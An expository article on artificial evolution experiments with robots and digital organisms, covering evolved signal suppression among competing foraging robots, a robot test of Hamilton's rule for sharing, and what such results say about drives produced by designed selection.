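# What artificial evolution experiments show about drives produced by designed selection

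## How artificial evolution works and what counts as a drive

Artificial evolution breeds robots, simulated creatures or computer programs over many generations by a process modelled on natural selection. Engineers use it to search for designs, and a satellite antenna is probably the best-known product. Biologists use it as an experiment. John Maynard Smith gave the reason in 1992: "so far, we have been able to study only one evolving system" (quoted in Winfield, 2024, *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*). That system is life on Earth, so anyone who wants to generalise about evolution has to build a second one.

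Some of the behavior that evolves in these experiments looks like motivation. Robots have evolved to hide food from one another, to share it, and to return to a charger before their batteries ran out, though nobody programmed them to do so. They evolved under designed selection, meaning that an experimenter set the rules that determine which individuals leave descendants, either by scoring them or by building the world in which they copy themselves. Human and animal motives evolved without such rules. The experiments therefore offer some evidence about which drives to expect when selection is designed and the social life that shaped our own motives is missing. The same question now comes up about AI systems.

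### One generation, step by step

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains how a computer can supply all three. Copying a data structure is replication, altering the copy at random is variation, and any rule about which structures get copied is selection.

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a maze experiment with a round, two-wheeled robot. The robot had eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other. Its controller, the small program or network that turns sensor readings into actions, had eight input neurons that fed two output neurons, one for each wheel. How the robot drove depended on the strengths of the connections between these neurons. The genome was a string of bits that encoded those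 strengths, and it contained no instructions about walls or corners.

Each of three populations had 80 genomes, which began as random bits. A generation then ran as follows:

1. The experimenters loaded each genome into a controller and let the robot drive.
2. A formula scored how efficiently it moved through the maze.
3. The genomes with the highest scores became parents.
4. The computer paired the parents, swapped stretches of bits between them (crossover) and changed a few bits at random (mutation).
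5. The new genomes went into the robots, and the round began again.

*Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* lists the usual ways to choose parents. Under roulette-wheel selection, a robot's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so a robot with 30 points is three times as likely to be chosen as one with 10. Ranking uses only the order of the scores, so a large lead gives no more advantage than a narrow one. Tournament selection compares a few candidates and chooses the one with the highest score.

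*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) gives typical figures for mutation. Its simulated robots had 33 genes of eight bits, and each bit had a 0.005 chance of flipping, or about 1.3 flips per genome per generation. Even this low rate gave selection plenty of variation to act on. When Waibel and colleagues deliberately introduced single mutations of moderate size, foraging performance changed by more than a quarter in over 40% of the robots.

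Most of the maze robots evolved to drive without collisions in under 100 generations. They also evolved two habits that the scoring formula did not specify. The best ones drove with the six-sensor side in front, although the formula scored both directions equally, because robots that led with the other side hit more corners and left fewer descendants. They also settled at about half their top speed and stayed there for another 100 generations, because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and a faster robot reached the wall before detecting it. Both habits came from the combination of the formula, the body and the maze, so someone who had read only the formula would not have predicted them.

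### Scores and open worlds

The formula in the maze experiment is a fitness function. The experimenter writes it to score each individual, and the scores determine which ones reproduce. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where a breeder who wants fast horses mates the fastest ones. Similarly, an engineer who wants a walking robot can score each robot by how far it gets before it falls.

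Open-ended selection has no fitness function. It is usually studied in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for memory and processor time. The programs that copy themselves most under the rules of their artificial world become common. The experimenter does not have to supply the first organism. *Computational Life* (2024) reports runs that began with random code on a two-dimensional grid, where a self-copying program arose on its own and quickly took over the whole grid.

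The experimenter still decides a great deal in such a world. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a memory with about half a million random programs of 32 bytes each. The system never copied programs itself. A program spread only if its code, when run together with a partner's, happened to write itself over the partner. But the researchers fixed the length of the programs, the mutation rate (a 1 in 64 chance per round that one byte would change) and how partners were chosen (an immediate neighbour 95% of the time). They also tested whether each program could correctly evaluate a polynomial. A program that passed had a 100% chance of getting an interaction, minus any deduction for the computing steps it had used, and one that failed had a 30% chance.

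The researchers gave each program 32 bytes, and the first copiers to spread filled nearly all of them with copying instructions. The number of tasks the population solved then fell because these copiers overwrote programs that could do the arithmetic. It recovered only after a copier evolved that needed just a few bytes, which left room for code that did useful work. When the researchers removed the arithmetic test, the compact copier still took over, but more slowly.

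The experiment also shows that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of selection, because the polynomial test works as a score even though passing it copies nothing. Avida, an older platform for digital organisms, is closer to breeding. It gives extra processor time to programs that solve tasks, and the programs copy themselves with a ready-made instruction. All of these count as designed selection.

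### When help can spread

Selection of either kind seems at first to rule out altruism, since an individual that pays to help another leaves fewer descendants by doing so. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 when the help spreads anyway:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness, meaning how much more likely than chance they are to share genes. Relatedness is 0 for random partners, 0.125 for cousins, 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for clones. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that another can raise three more. If the other is a full sibling, *r* × *b* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so the tendency to help spreads. If it is a cousin, the product is 0.375, so the tendency dies out. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives sterile worker ants as the textbook case.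 They help the queen, who passes on the genes they share with her.

Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance two robots are to share genes, so they may have nearly all their genes in common and still have a relatedness of zero if every pair in the population is equally alike.

In artificial evolution, an experimenter can set relatedness, *r*, by choosing which genomes to group together. Waibel and colleagues used groups of eight robots. Eight copies of one genome gave an *r* of 1, and eight genomes drawn at random gave 0. Seven copies of one genome and a single copy of another gave 0.75, because 42 of the 56 ways to pick a robot and then a groupmate give a matching pair. Hamilton's rule predicted when the robots would share food, even though they could not recognise kin or remember past encounters. Under the rule, sharing can evolve without affection if groupmates are related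 closely enough.

The designer also chooses the level of selection, which determines whether individuals reproduce based on their own score or their group's. Suppose a robot gives up one point and its groupmates gain three points between them. This lowers the giver's chance of reproducing if robots are selected on their own scores. If they are selected on the group's total, it raises the chance for every member, including the giver, because the group has gained two points overall.

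### The conditions behind human and animal motives

Ancestral social ecology means the conditions in which the social motives of humans and other animals evolved. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* summarises Martin Nowak's five mechanisms of cooperation, which cover most of these conditions: kinship, repeated encounters, reputation, clusters of cooperators, and competition between groups. Biologists usually trace a motive to particular conditions.

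- Kin groups stand behind attachment to family and the readiness to make sacrifices for it.
- Shared care of young extends this to the offspring of others. Among long-tailed tits, some birds help to feed chicks that are not their own, and Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that the helpers pay for it with lower survival.
- Repeated encounters make it worthwhile to return favours and to stop helping a partner who does not. Gratitude and resentment fit here.
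- Reputation lets help come back from third parties, which gives individuals a reason to care how others see them. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, call this the supposed biological basis of morality, though their own evidence is a game-theoretic model.

Kinship alone does not explain human cooperation. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports that people's networks of cooperation are much broader than their families, even though kinship remains a good predictor of who helps whom.

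An artificial world has features such as kinship and memory only if someone includes them. Waibel and colleagues included kinship but not memory, so their robots could evolve to share with clones but could not remember which robots had failed to share and treat them differently.

### Three meanings of "drive"

A drive is a lasting tendency to bring about or avoid some kind of outcome. People use the word for a pattern in behaviour, an internal reward or a represented goal, and establishing each takes different evidence.

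To establish a behavioural tendency, it is enough to count what individuals do and compare the count with chance. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes simulated robots that foraged in pairs, some always with a random stranger and others always with a clone. To measure how much helping would occur by chance, the experimenters made the partner invisible. Robots that had evolved among strangers helped less than this, so they were actively avoiding helping. The comparison establishes an aversion to helping in the behavioural sense, but it doesn't show what went on inside the controller.

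Only agents that learn during their lifetimes have an internal reward. The reward function provides the signal they learn from, and it can differ from the fitness function used to select them. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated agents whose fitness rose only while they were not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions by exhaustive search, not evolution, and the one that produced the highest fitness gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry alone. Showing that an agent has a drive in this sense requires reading its reward function, or changing it while keeping everything else the same. This is harder with animals because they have no predefined reward function and, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, evolution must have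 produced some inner preferences instead. Floreano and Keller's robots had no internal reward because their connections stayed fixed for life and they did not learn.

Of the things that might count as a drive, a represented goal has the strictest requirements. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about and if the individual wants that outcome at the time. Psychologists test for this by devaluation, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it is full. The rat should now press less if it was pressing because it wanted pellets, but carry on if it was pressing from habit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, see the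 ability to combine a goal with new knowledge in this way as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a goal-directed action looks like a habit if the devaluation is too weak. A robot with fixed connections and no memory could not pass the lever test, because it cannot learn what the lever does.

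Researchers can also look inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The moves alone cannot show whether the model had a goal of collecting keys or mistook the key for part of the task. The researchers therefore trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal square. This is better evidence than behaviour, although a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to the whole approach.

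On this account, a goal can emerge from an agent's interactions with its surroundings without being stored inside the agent. If that is right, researchers who search the controller may find no goal even when it is reasonable to say the agent has one. However, most robot experiments provide counts of behaviour, and those counts alone would still not be evidence of a stored goal.

### The answers on offer

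There are three views about which drives designed selection produces. The first is that selection by itself breeds selfishness and self-preservation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry come close to this view for open-ended selection in a 2026 abstract that The Living Library reprints. The second is that selection breeds whatever the selector rewards, such as speed in horses or sharing in robots. The third is that kindness needs special conditions, such as relatives who stay together or partners who meet again, which designers may not supply.

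An experimenter who scores whole groups both rewards kindness and supplies a special condition for it, so the two overlap more than they seem to. The disagreement is about what evolves by default, when the designer has some other task in mind and has not thought about kindness.

An experiment helps to decide between them if it is clear what led to more descendants, what tendency arose, and whether the tendency changed when the pressure changed. The last question most often goes unanswered. Artificial evolution has a great advantage over fieldwork in answering it, because the experimenter controls the whole process and can run it again with one rule changed. The simulations with strangers and clones changed only the robots' partners. Foraging success led to more descendants in both conditions, and each condition ran for 500 generations in ten separate populations. Helping fell to a very low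 rate in all ten populations when the partners were strangers, but rose to a high rate when they were clones. The maze experiment had no second condition, so to learn why its robots drove so slowly, the experimenters had to speed them up by hand, which made them crash.

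## Robots that competed for food and hid where it was

Unlike the maze experiment, a foraging experiment from Lausanne ran under four sets of rules. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues gave simulated robots a blue lamp; using it did not itself change their score. Under three sets of rules, the robots evolved to use the lamp in ways that helped each other find food. Under the fourth, unrelated robots competed for individual scores and evolved to light up away from the food, and a headline later called robots like these deceivers.

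### The arena and the four treatments

Ten robots shared a square arena three metres wide, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both gave off red light and looked the same from afar. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each source, grey for food and black for poison, and detecting its shade with sensors on the robot's underside. A trial lasted one minute, or 1,200 steps. A robot gained a point for every step it spent on the food disc and lost one for every step on the poison disc, and its score was the total over ten trials.

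A lit lamp at the food could save the other robots a trip to the poison. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it. Lighting the lamp put a robot at a disadvantage only because the light attracted others.

The controller connected ten inputs directly to three outputs through 30 connections, each encoded in eight bits of the genome. One input registered food and one registered poison. The other eight came from an all-round camera and measured the red and the blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks, and the third switched the lamp on whenever the weighted sum of the inputs was above zero. (Mitri's 2009 doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, covers the same experiment but adds an eleventh input with a constant value, which makes 33 connections.) The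 only memory was a trace in the food and poison inputs that faded by 5% every 50 milliseconds, losing half its strength in about 0.7 seconds.

In a network this small, hiding food may depend on little more than the strength of one connection, which is set by eight bits of the genome. A strongly negative connection from the food input to the lamp tends to switch the lamp off when the robot reaches food, and a strongly positive one tends to switch it on.

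Floreano and colleagues evolved populations of 1,000 robots, in 100 colonies of ten, for 500 generations. They varied the level of selection and the relatedness within colonies, which were made up of either ten clones or ten robots grouped at random. Under individual selection, the 200 robots with the highest scores became parents, whichever colony they came from. Under colony selection, all 200 robots in the best 20 colonies became parents, including any poor foragers. Each of the four resulting treatments had 20 separate populations that started from random genomes, plus control runs with the lamps disabled.

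All of this evolution took place in a physics simulator. The researchers then loaded an evolved genome into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

### Signals at the food and at the poison

Even without lamps, robots in every treatment evolved to find the food and stay there, and more than half reached it within 30 seconds. Clones under colony selection foraged best. Unrelated robots under colony selection foraged worst, probably because scoring the whole colony let bad foragers in good colonies become parents too.

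Comparing colonies with and without working lamps shows how communication affected foraging. According to Mitri's figures, the lamps raised foraging performance by 7.1% to 16.7% in three of the treatments and lowered it by 4.7% in the fourth.

| Colony members | Selection | Effect of the lamps on foraging | Where the robots lit up | Lamp use at the poison, where that was the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
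| Clones | Colony | Better | Near food (12 populations) or near poison (8) | 82.3% of the time |
| Clones | Individual | Better | Near food or near poison | 18.3% |
| Unrelated | Colony | Better | Near food or near poison | 24.0% |
| Unrelated | Individual | 4.7% worse | Away from food | – |

Two systems of communication evolved among clones under colony selection, even though the rules were the same. In 12 of the 20 populations, the robots lit up mainly near the food, and in all 12 they approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Both systems were honest, since a robot that responded to the light as its population usually did ended up nearer the food or further from the poison.

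Populations that signalled at the food did better, however. They scored 259.6 on average, nearly a third more than the 197.0 scored by those that signalled at the poison. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this is because a feeding robot can keep its lamp on for as long as it feeds, and because the blue light remains visible when the crowd around the food blocks the red light.

Even so, none of the eight populations changed to the better system in the last 200 generations. In a colony that avoids blue light, a mutation that makes members light up at the food drives the others away from it. A mutation that makes them approach blue light is just as harmful while the lamps still come on at the poison. Selection couldn't favor either change alone, so both would have had to happen together. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* makes the general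 point about animal communication that selection can only work on what earlier generations happened to have, and that chance supplies the new features. The 20 robot populations were scored the same way and had the same bodies and arena, so chance decided which signal each of them got.

In the two other treatments where the lamps helped, the same two systems evolved, but the poison signal was much weaker. Robots that used it lit up at the poison only 18.3% of the time in one treatment and 24.0% in the other. Populations also abandoned this weaker system more easily. In the last 200 generations, three populations of clones under individual selection and one population of unrelated robots under colony selection switched from the poison signal to the food signal.

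### Why clones signalled honestly

Clones helped each other even when each robot's own score decided whether it became a parent. This may seem odd, because a robot that lit up at the food could lose its place there to a colony-mate and lose points.

But the colony-mate had the same genome. If two clones swap places at the food, one gains what the other loses, and their shared genome is no worse off. If the light also brings robots to the food sooner, more copies of that genome get into the top 200. A clone can't cheat, because a mutation that turns off the lamp at the food does so in all ten robots, leaving none of them a signal to follow. In an unrelated colony, a robot with this mutation still benefits from the other nine lamps while attracting nobody to its own place. By Hamilton's rule, signalling among clones should spread whenever it helps the others more than it harms the signaller,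 because *r* is 1. Biologists call this way of counting *inclusive fitness*: a strategy does well through the individual's own survival and through the help it gives to relatives. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* applies this idea to robots.

Mitri tested the explanation in colonies of eight robots whose relatedness was 0 (strangers), 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1 (full clones). Selection was always individual. As relatedness rose, robots lit up more often near the food and less often near the poison or elsewhere, and they foraged better. Full clones did no better than colonies at 0.75, where seven of the eight robots were clones. When Mitri repeated the experiment with robots that could not see blue light, the link between relatedness and performance was no longer significant. This is good evidence that the signals, rather than some other advantage of living among clones, had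 caused the link.

The total time that robots spent with their lamps on did not differ significantly between the five levels of relatedness. But unrelated robots lit up in places where their light was less useful to others than the clones' light was.

Experiments on living bacteria have produced a similar pattern. Some bacteria release a chemical signal that coordinates the production of enzymes that benefit the whole group. In a selection experiment, *Conflict of interest and signal interference* found that lower relatedness partly broke down this system, reducing both the activity of a gene for making the signal and the amount of the enzymes. Unlike the robots, the bacteria cut down on the signal itself. But lower relatedness reduced cooperation in both, which makes it less likely that the robot result was peculiar to the arena.

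### How the food signal disappeared among unrelated robots

Only the unrelated robots under individual selection foraged worse with lamps than without. In all 20 populations, they tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of the 20, they still approached blue light, even though this would tend to lead them away from food. Floreano and colleagues guessed that the attraction was left over from an earlier stage, when the light had been useful.

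Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this guess by following the same treatment one generation at a time. They first took control of the lamps away from the robots and had each lamp light with a probability of 0.5 at every step, wherever the robot was, so no robot could signal anything. As selection made the robots better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it with their lamps. After generation 2 the area near the food was significantly brighter than the rest of the arena, and after generation 9 the robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

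The robots gave away the position of the food merely by feeding with their lamps on. Biologists call this kind of light a cue, because it helps those who see it but did not evolve for that purpose.

The researchers measured how much the light gave away. At every step before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from most to least blue light and noted which of them contained the food. This gave four proportions, *p*₁ to *p*₄, for how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest, and so on. From these they calculated the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and turned it into an index of information:

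*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

*I* = (*H*max − *H*) / *H*max

If the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, *H* takes its maximum value of 1.39 and *I* is 0. If the food is always in the brightest quarter, *I* is 1. It is also 1 if the food is always in the darkest quarter, because a robot could then find it just as easily by driving away from the light. A robot whose lamp reliably came on in the wrong place would therefore still give its competitors useful information, and selection could favour competitors that avoided the light.

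Next, the researchers let the lamps evolve. In the first three generations the robots lit up about half the time everywhere, since their genomes were random. Information rose as the robots began to gather at the food, and it peaked at *I* = 0.12 in generation 16. An index of 0.12 would result if the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

By then the light was attracting other robots. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that lit up there was more likely to lose its place, and robots that kept their lamps off at the food had more offspring. The information that the light gave about the food's location fell steeply between generations 16 and 46. From generation 22 onwards it was lower than in the experiment with random lamps. After generation 52 the robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the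 poison.

The robots' attraction to the light kept rising until generation 36, twenty generations after the light's information about the food had peaked, and then declined until about generation 200. It never disappeared, which fits the earlier guess that robots had started to follow the light while it was still a good guide. But the attraction was more than a leftover, because the light still carried some information about the food up to generation 500.

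### Why the hiding stayed incomplete

Robots could lose points by lighting up at the food, but selection did not remove the habit altogether. Mitri and colleagues explain that the loss depends on whether other robots follow the light. When nearly all of them do, they soon join the signaller, and it loses points. Once most robots keep their lamps off at the food, the light becomes a poor guide to it and the others respond less. A robot that still lights up there then attracts few followers and loses few points, so selection for hiding weakens. Meanwhile, mutation keeps producing robots that light up at the food, and eventually new ones arise as fast as selection removes them. The populations reached this balance after roughly 50 to 100 generations.

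The evidence for weakening selection is modest. In each generation, the researchers correlated the robots' scores with how often they lit up near the food, to measure how strongly selection acted against the habit. Selection against it tended to be stronger when the robots were more attracted to blue light, as the explanation predicts, but the average correlation was only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

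In an extra experiment to test the role of mutation, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and crossover to a hundredth of their usual values from generation 250 onwards. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, so mutation had been partly maintaining their habit of lighting up there. Yet the light was as informative as before, and the robots were as attracted to it. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food, and the larger group revealed about as much even though each robot lit up less often. Changing the use of the light could not have hidden the food completely, because the robots' presence also provided information.

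The balance allowed individual robots to behave very differently. Over the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there. Some 32.6% avoided blue light, and 36.1% were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average. The claim that the robots evolved to hide food therefore describes the population as a whole and is false of about one robot in nine.

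Mitri suggests that cheating and policing might reach a similar balance in animal societies. Effective policing makes cheats rare, and once they are rare an individual gains little by policing, so some cheating persists. The experiment did not test this because the robots could not punish each other.

### What the retellings get wrong

Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, reported the study for *National Geographic* and got most of the details right, including the room for eight robots at the food and the approximate shares of robots that did and did not light up there. But the article opens with ten machines prowling around an arena in a Swiss laboratory, whereas the evolution took place in computer simulations. It also describes a third of the robots as "strongly drawn" to blue light. In the original paper, this 36.1% were robots with more than twice the average attraction,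 and the average was tiny. The researchers had placed each robot near a lit one 100 times and subtracted the retreats from the approaches. The average result was about five, so a robot needed only a little over ten to count as "strongly drawn".

*Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, an academic summary, also mistakenly describes the poison as indistinguishable from the food. The robots could distinguish them, but only up close. If they couldn't, neither signal could have evolved, because the controller would have had no input indicating when to switch the lamp on.

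Some of the competing robots reportedly lit up after finding food but then drove behind the food source, which hid their light from the others. The only source for this is a personal communication. It is physically plausible, since objects in the arena did block light, but the published figures cannot confirm it because they count any robot touching the paper disc with its lamp on as signalling at the food, whichever side of the food it is on. Some or none of the 11.2% that often lit up there may have been hiding behind the source. Until someone publishes the robots' positions, the account should be treated as an anecdote and not as evidence that the robots had a second, cleverer way of concealing food.

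### Whether this was deception

Suppressing information is different from misleading others. A robot that turns its lamp off at the food leaves its rivals to search for themselves. A robot that turns its lamp on at the poison, when its rivals approach blue light, sends them somewhere harmful. (In seven of the eight populations of clones that lit up at the poison, the robots were doing neither, as their colony-mates avoided the light and benefited from the warning.)

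The unrelated robots' behaviour had elements of both. They switched their lamps off at the food more than anywhere else, which is suppression, but they still lit up in other parts of the arena, where the light could waste a follower's time. Suppression seems to have mattered more, because robots that ignored or avoided the light did not score higher than those that approached it, as they should have if it had mostly led robots astray. The highest average score, 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, went to robots slightly attracted to the light, and robots that were indifferent to it or mildly repelled did about equally well. By the end, the light was close to useless, but following it a little did no measurable harm.

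Biologists have a definition of deception that doesn't depend on what the signaller thinks or intends, so it can apply to birds, bacteria and robots with 30 connections. In Mitri's glossary, a deceptive signal is one that evolved because it leaves individuals that receive it worse off than those that don't. Great tits, for example, sometimes give false alarm calls at a crowded food source, and the birds that flee lose their meal. Researchers can test for deception in this sense by comparing how receivers and non-receivers fare.

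The glossary distinguishes this from an *unreliable* signal, which leaves receivers worse off than an accidental cue would. The unrelated robots' light fits that description well, because it carried less information than lamps that came on at random. It is less clear whether the light was also deceptive, and the Lausanne researchers changed how they described it. In 2007 they called it a "deceptive signaling strategy", noting that colonies with lamps did worse than colonies without them. In the 2009 thesis, Mitri wrote that the same result "looks like a deceptive communication system", but concluded from the later experiments that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" and were concealing information instead.

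The changed wording leaves open why colonies with lamps foraged 4.7% worse if the light did no harm to most of the robots that saw it. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue light, which scored only 0.01 on average. But robots that make up 2.3% of a population can lower its average by only about 2.3%, even if they score nothing, and that is half of the loss. Something else must account for the rest, possibly a misleading effect too small and widespread to show up in comparisons between individuals. Suppression still fits the evidence better, but the functional question is not completely settled.

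A more basic objection is that "deception" is the wrong word for what these robots do, regardless of the scores. In ordinary use, deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false, which requires some grasp of what they believe. Defenders of the functional definition can reply that it was never meant to capture this, since nobody can inspect a great tit's intentions but anyone can count how many birds flee and what they lose. That is a good reason for biologists to use the term among themselves, but not with readers who will take it in the ordinary sense. The *National Geographic* article shows how easily that happens, calling the robots "secretive" and "savvy" within a few paragraphs.

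The experiments establish a tendency in behaviour unusually well, because the tendency appeared or disappeared when the experimenters changed relatedness or the level of selection. They provide no evidence that the controllers contained an internal reward, since these robots, like those in the maze, did not learn. It is even harder to believe that the controllers represented a goal of keeping rivals away. The camera inputs measured only red and blue light, so a robot with its lamp off could affect another robot's controller only by blocking the light from something else. No input registered whether a rival was watching or still searching for food. A robot that had evolved to switch its lamp off at the food would probably have done the same if it had been alone in the arena.

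## When robots and digital organisms evolved to help each other

The signalling robots fitted Hamilton's rule only roughly, because the cost of lighting a lamp depended on how crowded the food was and the benefit depended on who could see the light. In their sharing experiment, Waibel and colleagues replaced the lamp with a choice whose cost and benefit they fixed. They could then calculate in advance how closely related the robots had to be for helping to spread.

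### Keeping food or sharing it

The robots were two centimetres wide and foraged in groups of eight, in an arena half a metre square with three black walls and one white one. A robot had to find one of eight food items, get behind it and push it to the white wall. Two outputs of its controller drove the wheels, and the third determined who got the reward when the food arrived. If the robot kept the reward, it received *c* points. If it shared, it received nothing, and the other seven robots divided *b* points equally between them. A robot's score was therefore:

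*c* × (items it kept) + (*b*/7) × (items the others shared)

Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to this score. The researchers varied relatedness only through how they put the groups together, not through the formula, and used five levels from 0 to 1. They combined each level with five ratios of cost to benefit, which were 0.01 and the four positive levels of relatedness. For each of the 25 combinations, 20 separate populations of 1,600 simulated robots evolved for 500 generations. The genomes began as random numbers, so the robots at first shared about half of the food they delivered.

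In the groups with a relatedness of 0.75, seven of the eight robots have the same genome, A, and the eighth has a different one, B. If keeping an item is worth 1 point and sharing it gives the other robots 4 points in total, split equally, then *c*/*b* is 0.25. When an A robot shares, each of the other seven gets 4/7 of a point. Six of them are also A, so 24/7 points, or about 3.4, go to copies of its own genome. When the B robot shares, no points go to copies of its genome. The average over all eight robots is (7 × 24/7 + 0) / 8 = 3 points, which equals *r* × *b*, or 0.75 × 4. The sharer gives up only 1 point, so sharing should spread, and in this treatment it did. If the benefit were only 1 point, sharing would send an average of 0.75 points to copies of the sharer's genome for every point given up, and it should die out.

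The table shows how sharing changed from its starting level of about a half.

| Relatedness | *c*/*b* = 0.01 | *c*/*b* = 0.25 | *c*/*b* = 0.5 | *c*/*b* = 0.75 | *c*/*b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fell | Fell | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| 0.25 | Rose | No trend | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| 0.5 | Rose | Rose | No trend | Fell | Fell |
| 0.75 | Rose | Rose | Rose | No trend | Fell |
| 1 | Rose | Rose | Rose | Rose | No trend |

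Sharing rose wherever relatedness was greater than *c*/*b* and fell wherever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, keeping and sharing benefited a genome equally, so chance should have raised sharing in some populations and lowered it in others. As expected, the average stayed near a half, but a standardised measure of the variation in sharing was 0.204, more than ten times as high as in the other treatments.

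Unrelated robots stopped sharing even when a shared item was worth a hundred times as much as a kept one (*c* = 1, *b* = 100). The selection pressure against sharing was weak at first. If every robot delivers one item and half of them share it, a robot receives about 50 points from the others whatever it does with its own item. Keeping that item adds 1 point, an advantage of about 2%. This was enough to bring sharing close to zero. Robots that all keep their food get a hundredth of the points they would have had if they had all shared.

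Unrelated robots sometimes evolve to work together, however. Floreano and Keller distinguish altruism from cooperation, which benefits both sides. They describe an experiment in which pushing a large token to the wall took at least two robots and earned a point for everyone in the group, while a small token earned a point only for the robot that pushed it. According to Winfield, robots in an arena with only large tokens evolved to push them together. When there were small tokens as well, each robot could do better for itself by pushing those. Unrelated robots did so, while related robots kept pushing the large ones.

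The sharing experiment, like the one with signalling robots, provides evidence only of a behavioural tendency. Waibel's robots could tell a groupmate from a food item, but they had no sensor to detect whether the others had collected anything, so sharing can't have been a response to need.

### Whether the rule was built in

The biologist Martin Nowak, who had written against Hamilton's rule, said the experiment "tells us nothing" about whether the rule correctly predicts what happens in actual biological systems (MIT Technology Review, 2011).

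A stronger objection is that the experiment shows little even about robots. Sharing was one of three outputs available from the start, and random controllers already used it half the time, so the ability to share did not have to evolve. The rest looks like algebra, because Hamilton's rule followed once the researchers had made reproduction proportional to points and fixed how the points and the clones were distributed.

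This is mostly right, so the experiment is very weak evidence that kindness arises unprompted. But derivations of the rule usually assume that each gene has a small effect and acts independently of the others, and the robots' 33 genes did not meet those assumptions. In the treatment worked through above, 432 of the single mutations that Waibel and colleagues introduced significantly changed how much a robot shared, and 189 of those also changed how much food it collected. In 58% of cases, the effect of a mutation depended on whether the robot carried another one. A mutation that increased sharing might have spread merely because it improved the robot's driving, which could have moved the switch away from the predicted point or blurred it. Random drift could also have hidden the switch. Any of these outcomes would have counted against using the simple rule for organisms with complicated genomes,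 but none occurred.

The experiment also could not have refuted Hamilton's rule for cases where costs and benefits don't simply add up, because a shared item was always worth the same, however many other robots were sharing. Such cases are common in nature, where two helpers together may achieve far more or less than twice what one does. Waibel and colleagues name this as one of the main reasons why biologists struggle to measure the costs and benefits of helping. Hatchwell and colleagues note that there have been relatively few empirical tests of the rule, and hardly any on vertebrates that breed cooperatively. The robot experiment provides the exact numbers that fieldwork lacks, but only because its designers left out these non-additive effects.

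### Giving to relatives in Avida

Unlike the robots, whose genomes were copied by a computer, the organisms in Avida copy themselves. Each is a short program, usually written with a set of 26 instructions, that occupies one cell of a grid whose opposite edges join up. To reproduce, it copies its instructions into a new daughter program, which it then splits off. According to *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, a new program replaces an existing one when the grid is full, so programs that copy themselves faster displace slower ones.

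Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, filled a grid of 3,600 cells with copies of a program that could only reproduce. Mutations could then insert new instructions for giving away metabolic units. A program with more of these units ran faster and so reproduced sooner. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, but the results were much the same as long as the recipient gained at least about three times what the donor lost. Each experiment consisted of 50 runs.

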